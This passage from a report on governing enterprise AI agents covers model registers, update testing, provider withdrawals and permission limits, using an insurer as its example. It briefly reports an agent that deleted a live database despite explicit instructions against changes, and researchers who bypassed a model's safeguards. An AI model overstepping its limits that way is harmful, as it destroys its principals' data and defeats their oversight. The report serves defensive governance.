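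The loader must also be separate from the agent's software. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that refuses a request if the model, a tool or the standing instructions differ from the approved version. The simulation makes these comparisons inside a single process. In a real system built that way, an attacker who controlled the process could report the approved values.

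### A compressed update, step by step

Suppose the vendor releases a 4-bit version of the claims model to cut running costs, and the insurer's update software installs it overnight.

1. The loader computes the new digest and finds no active entry. The vendor's signature is valid, so the loader starts the model with restricted status. Without a valid signature, it would not load the model.
2. The agent drops to read-only access. It can read claim files and draft decisions for handlers, but the payments system denies its requests. The new process has a new key, so it cannot use tokens issued to the old one. If the software had swapped the models without restarting, those tokens would have worked for up to five minutes.
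3. Handlers take over the agent's payments, about 250 a day. If each takes a handler two minutes, this adds roughly eight hours of work a day.
4. The insurer checks the new version and adds it to the register.
5. Payment rights return, first with a small budget and then in full.

In the fourth step, the evidence about the model's ancestry still applies if the insurer can repeat the compression and get the same files. The insurer has to rerun the behaviour tests and the scan on the compressed weights.

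Suppose the insurer runs both versions on 3,000 fresh claims. The compressed model alone gets 24 wrong, and the original alone gets 16 wrong. The difference of eight claims, or 0.27 percentage points, could easily be luck. But that does not show that the new version is as good, since a small test can miss a real decline. The insurer should calculate how much worse the new version could plausibly be:

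(24 − 16) / 3,000 + 1.645 × √(24 + 16) / 3,000 ≈ 0.0061.

The 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit, so the insurer can be about 95% confident that compression causes no more than 0.61 extra errors per 100 claims. The new version passes if the insurer decided beforehand to accept up to one extra error per 100. If it decided to accept only 0.5, it has to test more claims or keep the old version.

For the first week, the agent might have a daily budget of 5,000 euros while handlers recheck its payments, so it could lose at most 35,000 euros that week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a similar practice at AWS. Agents there start under mandatory human oversight, and their autonomy falls automatically when the system detects a security event.

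The same report says model developers should announce material changes, such as fine-tuning, and enterprises that deploy agents should renew their checks. A vendor might not consider compression a material change, so the insurer should rely on the digest rather than an announcement. The insurer could also have avoided the interruption. It holds the old weights, so it can switch off automatic updates and keep the approved version running until the new one passes.

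### Hosted models that change

The insurer cannot keep an old copy of its coding model, and it has no digest it can check to detect the provider's changes. It should approve a dated version where the provider offers one, and have its gateway reject requests that use a general model name. The gateway can also compare the model name returned with each answer against the register, and restrict the agent if the names differ.

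The provider can change its filters or standing instructions even when the insurer uses a dated version of the model, so the insurer has to keep comparing the service's answers with earlier ones.

If the insurer compares them weekly, with the same 5% false-positive rate as before, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Acting only when a second test with new prompts also fails cuts this to about 12%, but a real change then takes longer to confirm. If each test detects the change 80% of the time, the insurer has a 64% chance of confirming it in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. After a first failure, the insurer could keep the agent away from its most sensitive programs until the second result arrives.

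If the enterprise confirms that something has changed, it has a reason to rerun the programming tasks, but it doesn't yet have proof that the model got worse. Meanwhile, the agent can still suggest edits to unimportant programs.

Retirements are easier to handle because the provider announces the dates, but approving a replacement takes time. Suppose the insurer needs four weeks to test the new model, four to agree on contract terms and two for restricted use. OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4.1, which would leave the insurer about three weeks to choose a replacement. The register should therefore alert the person responsible as soon as the provider publishes a retirement date.

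### When a model disappears overnight

Sometimes a provider disables a model without notice. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

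The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in its headline. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls, according to the technology newsletter Silicon Sands News (2026).

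If the insurer's coding agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have been unavailable for almost 19 days. The order arrived when it was almost midnight in much of Europe. Most of the insurer's programmers are foreign nationals under US law, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. Buying the same model through another cloud platform would not have helped, because Anthropic had to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform too.

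Customers could not have predicted this by testing the model, and they lost access suddenly however good their evidence about it was. The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and it complied with the order while objecting to it.

The insurer therefore needs a substitute it has already tested. A useful measure, which Silicon Sands News recommends to company boards, is the number of days needed to move a working process to a different family of models while keeping quality acceptable. An insurer that needs ten weeks to approve a replacement from scratch would still have been testing it when Fable 5 became available again.

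The substitute needs its own entry and permissions, because the evidence about Fable 5 does not apply to it. It may call tools incorrectly, refuse different requests or write less secure code under the same instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout and might have been the quickest replacement, but another order could cover all of one provider's models. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers would be safer from withdrawal, though perhaps less capable. If it does worse in the tests, the insurer can approve it for fewer tasks. The insurer should also use the substitute for real work now and then, because a model tested once in January may no longer work with the tools programmers use in June.

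The model differed slightly from the one customers had approved when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. An agent listed as using Fable 5 would therefore sometimes use Opus 4.8, so the insurer would have to rerun its programming tasks and approve both models.

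No provider can switch off the claims model, but the insurer may have to withdraw it after news of a flaw in its base model. Going back to last year's version would not help if it uses the same base model. The substitute should come from a different model family, or claims handlers should be ready to take over.

### How far strict permissions can replace model assurance

Security specialists disagree about how much of this work an enterprise needs if it restricts its agents tightly. Silicon Sands News advises companies to limit an agent's authority before trying to improve its behaviour. Narrow credentials, isolated machines and human approval for serious actions limit the damage from every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has anticipated. These controls also remain in force when the model changes, whereas test results may no longer apply after an update.

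*The agent stack is missing two layers* (Debique, 2026) gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a company's live database in July 2025. It did so during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions in capital letters not to change anything. A credential without permission to delete the database would have prevented this, whichever model the agent used. Debique works for Oleria, which sells identity software, but the argument for limiting permissions does not depend on its products. The argument is especially strong for backdoors that a scan has missed.

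One objection is that useful agents need permissions too broad to provide this protection. Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, points out that people authorise an agent's goal and leave it to work out the actions, some of which they did not expect. If the goal is open-ended, nobody can specify in advance exactly which actions it covers. Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent to make the claims search faster. The agent may need to change three programs, install a library and alter a database, and the programmer cannot list these steps without first doing much of the work. The headline of Townsend's *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (2026) describes the same dilemma for heads of security.

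Debique also thinks the choice of model matters, and points to the different prices that Anthropic's two models got in Project Deal.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of agent. Montenegro accepts that many agents now in use follow fairly predictable steps, and that existing methods of accountability mostly work for them. The insurer's payments are an example. It can count, cap and often recover them, so strict limits protect it more than another month of model tests would. But those limits don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, so the insurer also needs evidence about the model's judgement, or a handler to check each refusal.

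The coding agent is a harder case, because broader permissions would make it more useful but also make the model's judgement matter more, and this is the model the insurer can find out least about. Until the provider offers better evidence, the insurer should keep having a programmer review every change first, even though the agent will save less time.
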